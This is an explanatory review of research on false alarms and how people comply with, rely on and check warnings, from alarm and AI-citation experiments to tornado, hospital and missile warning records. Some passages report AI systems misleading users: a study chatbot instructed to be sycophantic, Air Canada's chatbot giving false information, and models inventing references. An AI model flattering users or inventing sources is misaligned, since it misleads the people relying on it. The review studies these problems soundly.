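In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance (responding when an alarm sounds), and misses should weaken only reliance (being willing to relax while it is silent).

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) tested whether the two effects are separate. In the experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 faults but also raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth had an alarm that raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

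Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Students whose alarm missed faults agreed with its silence less often, but responded every one of the few times it sounded. False alarms harmed students' responses both to the alarm and to its silence. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms were worse at telling faults from normal readings than those whose alarm was prone to misses. They also tracked the target much less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these students were watching the gauge themselves, although their alarm had never missed a fault.

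Each group had only eight students, so the finding needed repeating. It also has another possible explanation. The false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who glanced at the gauge early in a trial may have been preparing for an almost certain alarm rather than doubting that silence meant nothing was wrong.

Wiczorek and colleagues raised a different objection, that the lopsided result might have arisen because each faulty alarm in experiments like this one made only one kind of error. They therefore built systems that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green light as a guide, and learned after each image whether they had been right.

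The asymmetry remained. When the share of correct green lights varied between 75% and 95%, compliance with red lights did not measurably change. But when the share of correct red lights fell from 95% to 75%, students stopped relying on green lights, although 90% of those were correct in both cases. So perfect systems do not explain the asymmetry. Neither does the idea that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, since every image had a light and every error brought feedback. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses so much that any failure makes them start watching for themselves.

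Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but their experiments were poorly suited to detecting such an effect. They varied how common faults were, so silence was also most trustworthy in the groups with the most false alarms. This could have hidden any harm that false alarms did to reliance.

Even if one false alarm does more damage than one miss, a designer should not always accept more misses to reduce false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. When the alert was made more sensitive, the pilots complied with it less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. The change cut misses from 10 to 4 among 46 conflicts, while the share of alerts that were true fell only from 78% to 72%. The difference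 was far greater in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, where 56% of alarms were true for one group of students and 100% for another.

### False alarms with a reason people can see

People don't treat all false alarms alike. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, notes that people tend to distrust a detector when it fails on images that look easy to them. They use their own eyesight to judge what the machine should have been able to see.

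Researchers call a warning to a driver an *unnecessary alarm* if the driver can see what set it off, such as a pedestrian who turns out to be standing still, and a *false alarm* if the road is empty. In one simulator experiment, 80 drivers went through critical situations in city traffic. Some had a warning system that was always right. Others had one that was right 60% of the time and whose errors were either all false alarms or all unnecessary alarms.

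False alarms made drivers less likely to comply with later warnings and led them to rate the system less favourably. Unnecessary alarms had neither effect, although the systems that gave them were wrong just as often. Compliance fell only when warnings combined a sound with a visual signal. Even drivers with an unreliable system braked earlier and had fewer dangerous moments than drivers with no warnings.

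Another simulator experiment, on collision warnings, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust in later warnings and their compliance with them, while unnecessary alarms increased both.

The drivers' reaction makes sense because a warning about a harmless pedestrian shows that the system can detect pedestrians, while a warning about nothing suggests a fault. The same applies to the monitoring program that reported a theft when the cause was a backup. If the message gives the size and time of the transfer, 40 gigabytes out of the customer database at 2:10, the engineer can find the backup and see that the program measured the transfer correctly. If the message contains only the word "theft", she may conclude that the program raises alarms for no reason.

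### Fewer warnings or a stated probability

Someone who issues warnings can reduce false alarms by warning only when the danger is more likely, but they will then miss more real dangers. They can also keep warning as before and say how likely the danger is. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 354 psychology students.

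The students managed a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each day, they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. The forecasts were based on real ones from two cities in Washington State. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%.

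A computer aid advised many of the students whether to salt. The researchers varied the number of false alarms by changing the chance of freezing at which the aid began recommending salt, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the group (LeClerc, 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, dissertation). Some students also saw the chance of freezing.

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports the main results. At the normal level of false alarms, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false, compared with 38 of 56 (68%) at the higher level. Students who received the nine extra false alarms followed the advice less, trusted it less and earned less money from their decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn describe the effect as moderate, and believe it is the first significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions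 shown in a controlled experiment.

The extra recommendations were also slightly bad advice. Only two of the 11 came before a freezing night, so following them all would have cost $11,000 to avoid $10,000 in penalties. Some of the students' reluctance was therefore justified. But they couldn't tell which recommendations were the extra ones, so their distrust could also lead them to reject good advice.

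Stating the probability raised both compliance and the quality of decisions more than issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms did. An earlier experiment in LeClerc's dissertation suggests why advice alone works poorly. In a similar game, the aid recommended salting in 42 of 60 trials, and 25 of those 42 nights stayed above freezing. On average, students followed its advice for only three trials before giving up on it. Explaining how the aid worked and why following it would benefit them in the long run did not help.

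In another of his experiments, students who got both the advice and the chance of freezing did better than students who saw only the temperature forecast. Their decisions had an average expected cost of about $1,034, compared with $1,121 for the other group. LeClerc suggests that a probability lets people apply their own tolerance for risk and makes a warning look less like a mistake when no ice follows. If a forecaster says there is a 20% chance of ice, people should expect no ice on four out of five such nights.

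The probabilities in these games came from real forecasts, whose accuracy meteorologists can measure. If the engineer's program reports a 20% chance of theft, the number helps her only if about one in five such messages has been true.

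## Experiments on supplying evidence with an AI system's claims

Unlike a red warning light, an AI system can attach evidence to its claims, such as a link, a quoted passage or an explanation in its own words. The students in the chemical plant experiment usually checked an alarm when the check took eight seconds and was never wrong. But evidence from an AI system takes longer to read and may be irrelevant or invented. It can help people reject a false claim only if they read it and can tell from it that the claim is false.

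### Citations that few people open

About 18% of the Google searches in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) produced an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI with links to its sources. People clicked on one of those sources in 1% of visits to such pages. They stopped browsing altogether on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. Searches that produce a summary may be easier to answer, which would explain part of that difference.

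Chatbot users click on references more often, but still infrequently. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users clicked on references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time, the highest rates of any system tested. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references.

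Citations affect people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers added zero, one or five citations to the answers. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got citations to pages picked at random from those found for other people's questions. Moving the mouse over a citation showed its address.

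Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that one citation raised trust as much as five. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (10%), and more than half of the participants never checked one.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues expected this because people tend to monitor what they distrust. But checking could also have lowered trust, because some participants would have found an address that had nothing to do with their question.

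In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger test with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read answers to questions such as how often adults need vaccines, and rated them on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Some saw the answers with reference links, and the researchers varied whether the links were valid or either broken or invented.

Links in an AI system's answers made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. Invalid links had as much effect as valid ones. People with less education responded more strongly to links. Coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in its text lowered trust, even when the confidence was high.

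An unopened link deserves little credit, because a language model can invent a reference as easily as any other detail.

### Evidence in the same window

People open evidence far more often when it is in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

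Everyone could click to reveal the two documents the model had based its verdict on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. A third group instead read a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, compared with 52% for the explanation and 41% for the verdict. Warren and colleagues suggest that people read more than in earlier studies partly because they didn't have to follow a link to another website. The fact-checking task may also have seemed more serious than answering ordinary questions.

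Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They clearly told the two apart, but they accepted these errors even though the evidence was one click away. If doing more research counts as the right response to a wrong verdict, 69% of their decisions were right. The experiment can't show how much the documents contributed, because every group had access to them.

People who trusted the system less used the documents in more of their decisions. The correlation was −0.29, so trust accounted for about 8% of the variance in how often people used the documents. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". However, participants rated their trust after finishing the task, and some said they had lost trust because a verdict contradicted the documents. Reading the evidence may therefore have caused some of the distrust.

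The main analysis doesn't test whether distrustful people made better decisions because they used the documents more. A comparison between the groups suggests that opening more documents didn't help much. Among people given no real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Yet that group got about 69% of its decisions right, compared with 70% for people who read about the model's uncertainty and 68% for people who read an explanation of the verdict. The explanations pointed to the relevant passages, which may have made up for opening fewer documents.

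People also had trouble judging the documents. The researchers had removed the sources' names and told participants to consider all the documents reasonably reliable. Some tried to guess the sources from the style, and some found a document more credible because it contained statistics.

### Finding the evidence or recommending a verdict

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people judge an AI system's answers. Their 162 American participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, an answer might give Alberta, Canada, as the location of a study of the capercaillie, a Scottish bird.

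One group could read and search the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that an ordinary search method selected as the best match for the answer. The last group saw only a second AI's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
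|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The three groups were about equally accurate overall, and the small differences could be due to chance. But people who read the AI's explanation accepted far more of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy still looked good because most answers were right, and accepting all of them would have scored 70%. If 90% of the answers had been wrong, and people had still accepted right answers and wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would have been 75% with the full article, 81% with the three paragraphs and 46% with the explanation.

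Most alarms about rare events may be false, so it matters how much more often readers accept right answers than wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a reader's approval (the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted) is about 3.5 with the full article, 4.4 with the paragraphs and 1.6 with the explanation. If a colleague tells the engineer that he has checked a report and it is true, she should ask whether he read the logs or only the agent's account of them.

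Failure to open the evidence can't explain these errors, because Irons and colleagues excluded responses on articles for which participants appeared not to have used the support. People in the explanation group said they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or paragraphs. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3.

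The experiment was a hard test for explanations because participants expected a second AI to check each answer, but the researchers had instructed it to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway, and the researchers left those objections in. An AI that argued both for and against an answer might cause fewer errors. Irons and colleagues cite evidence that arguing both sides reduces overreliance without eliminating it.

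Explanations did much less harm in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. People who read an explanation of the verdict used 39% of the wrong verdicts, while people without a real explanation used 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants could compare the explanation with the documents, and some said they had spotted errors that way. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the explanation replaced the article, so the harm may come more from having nothing to check an AI's argument against than from reading the argument.

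The explanation reduced accuracy most when the answer was a list or a summary. The kind of support made little difference to accuracy when the answer was a single fact, such as a location. A report of a theft is more like a summary, because the engineer has to combine several records to judge it.

### Doubting, checking and relying

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) uses the case in a review of what people do when an AI adviser carrying an organisation's name makes something up.

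They distinguish three things that researchers often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking, verification is comparing it with another source, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. A customer can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error.

Little is known about how many customers doubt such advisers, check their answers or rely on false ones. The review contains no new experiment, and Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of real organisations' advisers. Most of the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as searching for products or answering quiz questions with an AI's help. All 18 studies in their summary examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. It is therefore unclear whether a company's name on a chatbot makes people check less.

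Liu and colleagues (2026) found that doubt doesn't always protect people. They inserted plausible falsehoods into a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. People who relied on the chatbot least tended to read the task carefully, while the most reliant often copied whole paragraphs. Some of them hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

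An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while adding sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that people in that experiment who verified the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though they still accepted some wrong ones.

This seems to conflict with the finding that invalid links raise trust, but the sources in the study by Kim and colleagues were high-quality pages with correct information, so anyone who opened one beside a wrong answer could see the contradiction. Still, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' reputation mattered more than their content.

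### When the data cannot settle a claim

Sometimes the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes a claim. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, included one such claim in an article about the film industry. They gave 22 readers the article, data on 1,724 films and four tools. Readers could ask an AI checker for a verdict, chat with an AI, search the data as a table or draw their own charts. They could label a claim verified, misleading or unverifiable.

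Three of the six claims planted in the article were true, two were misleading and one couldn't be settled from the data. The researchers compared 79 of the readers' verdicts on these claims with the AI checker's.

| | Verdicts compared | Readers correct | AI checker correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 45 | 42 | 44 |
| Misleading claims | 29 | 15 | 12 |
| Claim the data can't settle | 5 | 3 | 0 |

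The AI checker always labeled the unsettled claim either verified or misleading. Readers correctly judged it unverifiable in three of their five verdicts. Five verdicts are too few to show that people are generally better at recognizing such claims, and these readers had an advantage because most knew a lot about data and used AI every day.

Readers were less confident when they judged a claim unverifiable. Across all the claims they investigated, their average confidence in that verdict was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 6.6 for "verified" and 6.3 for "misleading". They may have wondered whether the answer was in the data and they had missed it. The engineer faces the same doubt when she finds no trace of a theft.

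Readers who can't tell whether a claim is true may also reject it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only three paragraphs of an article rejected about 16% of the right answers, while people who had the whole article rejected 9%. The researchers speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs weren't enough to confirm it. If people responded to an alarm the same way, they would treat a gap in the logs as proof that nothing happened.

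The misleading claims show that accurate data can make a bad argument convincing. The claim that caused most of the mistakes began with the fact that dramas have the highest average rating and concluded that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. Anyone who looked up the ratings could confirm that fact. Similarly, confirming that a large transfer took place doesn't show that it was a theft.

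### Warning people in general

A company can also warn people that its AI may be wrong and leave them to be careful. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as justified. Such a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong.

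Some participants saw no warning. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation. One version said that the chatbot was an AI, another added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the strongest also said that this had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

Saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people see the chatbot as less trustworthy and less objective, and made them less likely to use it again. These effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect on how right people thought they were, or on how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change people's opinion of such a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence.

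The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the two stronger warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the statistically significant drop of 0.11 in how objective the chatbot seemed. The data are compatible with no effect on that belief or with a drop of about 0.2. The estimated effects on willingness to make amends were closer to zero. The trial also concerned people's view of their own conduct, which may be harder to change than their view of a factual claim.

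However, trials with factual tasks support the same conclusion. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another trial, by Spearing and colleagues, warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of particular false statements. Some people may even take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, as a few did in a small survey in Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026).

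The same general warning appears above true and false answers, so it can't help people tell them apart. People who heed it will reject more of both. In a 2025 experiment with 400 people, also included in the review, Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer and two other measures could each reduce reliance on wrong answers but generally didn't help people rely on the AI at the right times.

More specific warnings have worked better. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found that telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them detect its errors in three kinds of task. A warning that the monitoring agent often mistakes backups for thefts would give the engineer something specific to look for, unlike a general warning that it can make mistakes.

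### How many people have to open the evidence

Adding a citation can leave people no better protected than before, because it reassures everyone who doesn't open it. Suppose people accept 70% of an AI system's false claims when it cites nothing. With a citation, those who don't open it accept 75%, and those who do accept 25%. These figures are invented, but if 10% of people open the citation, the share of false claims accepted is

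0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 75% = 70%

People who check the source catch some errors, but everyone else trusts the claims more, which cancels the benefit. If 60% of people open the evidence, as might happen when it appears in the same window, the group as a whole accepts only 45% of the false claims. But if the evidence is one-sided and those who open it still accept 60% of the false claims, the figure for the whole group falls only to 66%.

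Evidence should lead people to accept fewer false claims while leaving them willing to accept true ones. The first result alone doesn't show that evidence works, because people could achieve it by rejecting everything. A theft report should therefore quote the relevant lines from the traffic records in the message itself, where the engineer will see them. It should also say which backups were running at the time, so she can look for a harmless cause before reading the agent's conclusion.

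In the experiments by Warren and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, the underlying documents were genuine even when the AI's answer was wrong, so careful readers had a fair chance of finding the error. They would lose that chance if the AI could forge the documents.

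## Records of tornado, hospital and missile warnings

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and most participants used an alarm or adviser for only an hour or two. Records of real warning systems cover people who could die if they ignored a true warning, and who may have heard warnings from the same source for decades. But people aren't randomly assigned to places with many false alarms, so if they respond less often there, the reason could be the false alarms or something else about the place, such as weaker storms or a lack of shelters. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

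### Deaths and injuries where false alarms are common

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the ratio varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in casualty records from 1986 to 2004. They adjusted for factors such as the strength of the tornado and how early the warning came, and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They found the effect whichever size of area and length of time they used to calculate the ratio.

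The national false alarm ratio fell during those years, and Simmons and Sutter estimated that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. But forecasters can also cut false alarms by waiting for stronger signs of a tornado, which makes them miss more tornadoes and give less notice of others. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally, so they doubted that the National Weather Service could save lives by trading one for the other.

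Forecasters have since moved towards fewer false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms despite the risks. If his earlier estimate still holds, this change may bring little benefit.

Casualty records don't show what people did when a warning came. The additional deaths in areas with many false alarms may have occurred because residents ignored warnings, or because those areas differed in some other way that the adjustments missed. To find out which, researchers have to ask residents how they responded.

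### What residents say they did

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, completing the interviews for each event within a month. They compared what each person said they had done in response with the county's actual false alarm ratio over about three years.

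People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The difference was largest for sheltering. For every increase of ten percentage points in the ratio, the odds that someone sheltered instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct statistical evidence that false alarms affect what people do in a tornado, but urged caution in interpreting it.

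One reason for caution is that the study covered only 17 events, so the researchers had at most 17 different false alarm ratios to compare, however many people they interviewed. Their analysis also left out storm strength, although two of the events were false alarms and others included tornadoes in the second-strongest category. If the counties with high ratios had milder storms, residents there had less reason to shelter. Only 11% of sampled households took part, and 31% of participants were over 65, compared with an average of 13% in their counties.

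*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such fall in protective action. In 2016, the researchers ran four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. Participants who had received a tornado alert said whether they had responded physically, for example by going to a safe place or collecting supplies. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio over the previous five years nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had responded.

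To put both results on the same scale, the table shows how the odds of taking any protective action change when the actual false alarm ratio is ten percentage points higher. These changes are calculated from the published estimates.

| | Best estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 18% lower | 28% lower to 7% lower |
| Lim and colleagues, first two surveys | 6% higher | 3% lower to 15% higher |
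| Lim and colleagues, last two surveys | 3% higher | 6% lower to 13% higher |

If 70% of residents act in one county, 18% lower odds mean that about 66% act in the other. Lim and colleagues surveyed enough people to detect a difference of that size, so their result can't be dismissed as too imprecise.

One possible explanation is that false alarms were so common everywhere in the surveys that a few more made no difference. The average participant lived in a county where 87% or 88% of tornado warnings had been false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false.

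The two studies also measured responses differently. Lim and colleagues counted collecting supplies and going to a safe place as the same response, so they could have missed a drop in only sheltering, the response for which Trainor and colleagues found the largest effect. Lim and colleagues also asked about past tornadoes instead of one in the last few weeks, so their participants had more time to forget what they had done.

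### Few people know how often the warnings are false

Most residents seem to think false alarms are rare, although the cry-wolf explanation assumes that people notice them. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). About 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas had been false. In the first two surveys by Lim and colleagues, the average answer was 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, and answers did not correlate with the county's actual false alarm ratio.

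The difference between 39 and 87 may exaggerate the error. Participants rated how frequent false alarms were, from 0 ("never") to 100 ("certainly"). Someone who gets one tornado warning a year, always false, could reasonably answer that false alarms are infrequent. These ratings also had almost no correlation with participants' ratings of the alerts' accuracy. If people had thought the question was about the share of warnings that were false, those who gave higher answers should have rated the alerts as less accurate.

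People also disagree about what a false alarm is. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while it is in force. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. Someone who sees a violent storm pass without a tornado may not think of the warning as false, much as drivers in the simulator experiments didn't fault their warning system for alerts about a pedestrian they could see. Forecasters don't usually tell the public afterwards that a warning was false, so residents can judge only by what they see or hear for themselves.

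Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found a stronger connection between the actual record and people's opinions of how accurate the warnings were, which depended partly on the record where they lived. Their 2013 conference version describes the data as an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, matched with the archive of warnings. Those who thought the system made many errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. People may behave differently when a real tornado is coming.

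In contrast, Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 8% higher for every ten points on the scale. People who thought the alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted. Both results could come from people who follow the weather closely, because they notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

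In the analysis by Trainor and colleagues, the actual false alarm ratio predicted what people did, but their own estimate of it didn't. People may become less responsive after false alarms without keeping count of them. Or the ratio may be higher in places where people have other reasons not to shelter.

### When people want confirmation or have nowhere to go

People can take a warning seriously and still not act on it at once. Lim and colleagues asked participants how they would respond to the next warning after a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, 55% to look for more information before deciding whether to act, and about 38% to second-guess the warning. In Carnation, Washington, where emergency sirens had repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that another alarm would have made her panic, but that she "would have waited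 to try to figure out whether it was real or not".

Others have nowhere safe to go. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in southern Georgia on one day in January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond to it, although the local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day and people could have grown tired of them. Many felt they had no safe place to shelter. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter.

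The researchers could interview only survivors, and people who ignored the warnings may have been more likely to die. Still, the interviews show why counting the people who sheltered is a poor way to measure how many believed the warning. A cry-wolf effect is one reason people stay where they are, but the tornado studies disagree about how much it matters. Even if fewer false alarms led more people to believe the warnings, a family in a manufactured home would still need a shelter to go to.

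### Hospital monitors

Nurses hear far more false alarms than people in tornado country do, and researchers can observe how they respond. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the monitors of 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged about 89% of them false. Each bed produced an average of 187 audible alarms of all kinds a day.

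Hospital monitors also sound alarms for harmless reasons, such as when a child's heart rate passes a limit only because the child is crying. Hospital researchers call an alarm *actionable* if it is correct and warrants treatment or a consultation.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours to find out whether non-actionable alarms slow their responses. About 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care were non-actionable, as were 99% of those on an ordinary ward. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, nurses responded more slowly if the same patient had produced 30 to 79 non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours than if there had been fewer, and more slowly still if there had been 80 or more.

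*Alarm fatigue*, in which staff become less responsive after hearing too many alarms, could explain this result. But the nurses may also have reasoned well. If a patient's monitor has sounded 80 times in two hours because of a loose sensor, its next alarm is less likely to mean an emergency than one from a monitor that has been quiet all night.

A larger study by the same group partly supports the second explanation. Bonafide and colleagues filmed the care of 100 children on an ordinary ward for about 550 hours for *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017). Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours was not associated with how fast the nurse responded.

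Nurses typically took about 10 minutes to respond to an alarm, but only about 1 minute when it signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. They came in 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that required treatment, compared with 10.7 minutes if not. They seem to have used both the type of alarm and the patient's earlier alarms to decide which were urgent. They also slowed down during the shift, from about 6 minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth, which looks more like tiredness or a growing workload than a judgement about any one monitor.

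Frequent alarms also slow staff less when they respond to the most serious ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. In the two busier ones, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132 seconds. Responses slowed by one second for every additional 128 alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, but for every additional 5 or so for low-severity ones. These figures don't separate false alarms from real ones, and they measure how quickly staff confirmed an alarm, not how quickly they treated the patient.

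Hospitals also use models that warn of an illness before a clinician has diagnosed it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a sepsis model that the software company Epic had sold to hundreds of American hospitals. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, occurred in 7% of the 38,455 hospital stays they examined. The model would have raised an alert in 18% of the stays. Only 12% of those alerts would have been for patients who had sepsis, and the model missed two thirds of the patients who did. Epic has since revised it.

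A nurse can check an alarm by walking to the bedside, and can check a sepsis alert by examining the patient and ordering tests. An officer who receives a warning of nuclear missiles has only minutes and may have no direct way to verify it.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow. Soviet satellites watched American missile bases for the heat of a launch, and Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether a warning was real. The computer reported one missile launch, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations with the United States were unusually tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people.

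Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He gave his reasons years later in interviews, including those David Hoffman used in *The Dead Hand* (2009), so they may be more orderly than his thinking was that night.

| Petrov's reason | What he could and could not check |
|---|---|
| An American first strike would use far more than five missiles | He could count the reported launches, but couldn't know American plans or whether more missiles would follow |
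| The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it | He knew its weaknesses from his own work on it, but an unreliable system can still be right |
| The warning had passed some 30 levels of automatic checks very quickly | He could see that it had passed, but not why |
| Staff watching the satellites' images saw no missile | He could ask them, but the boundary between day and night made the launch area hard to see |
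| Soviet ground radars had detected nothing | He could ask, but missiles launched in America would not have come over the horizon yet |

The small number of missiles was probably Petrov's best reason for doubting the warning. To use invented numbers, suppose he thought there was 1 chance in 10,000 of an American attack that night, and that the system would falsely report an attack on 1 night in 1,000. If every attack would have set off this warning, the chance that it was real would have been about 9%. If only 1 attack in 50 would have begun with so few missiles, the chance would have been about 0.2%. Petrov later put the odds at about 50-50.

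None of Petrov's checks could show in time whether the warning was false. The satellites' sensors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust, so rereading the same data would have repeated the error. Radar was a much better check because it was independent of the satellites, but it could confirm or rule out an attack only after most of the time for a decision had gone. When no missiles arrived, Petrov learned that he had been right to report a false alarm.

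### The North American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, had a better way to check an alarm. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and several American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the operators of the warning satellites and radars, none of whom had detected a launch. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system by mistake.

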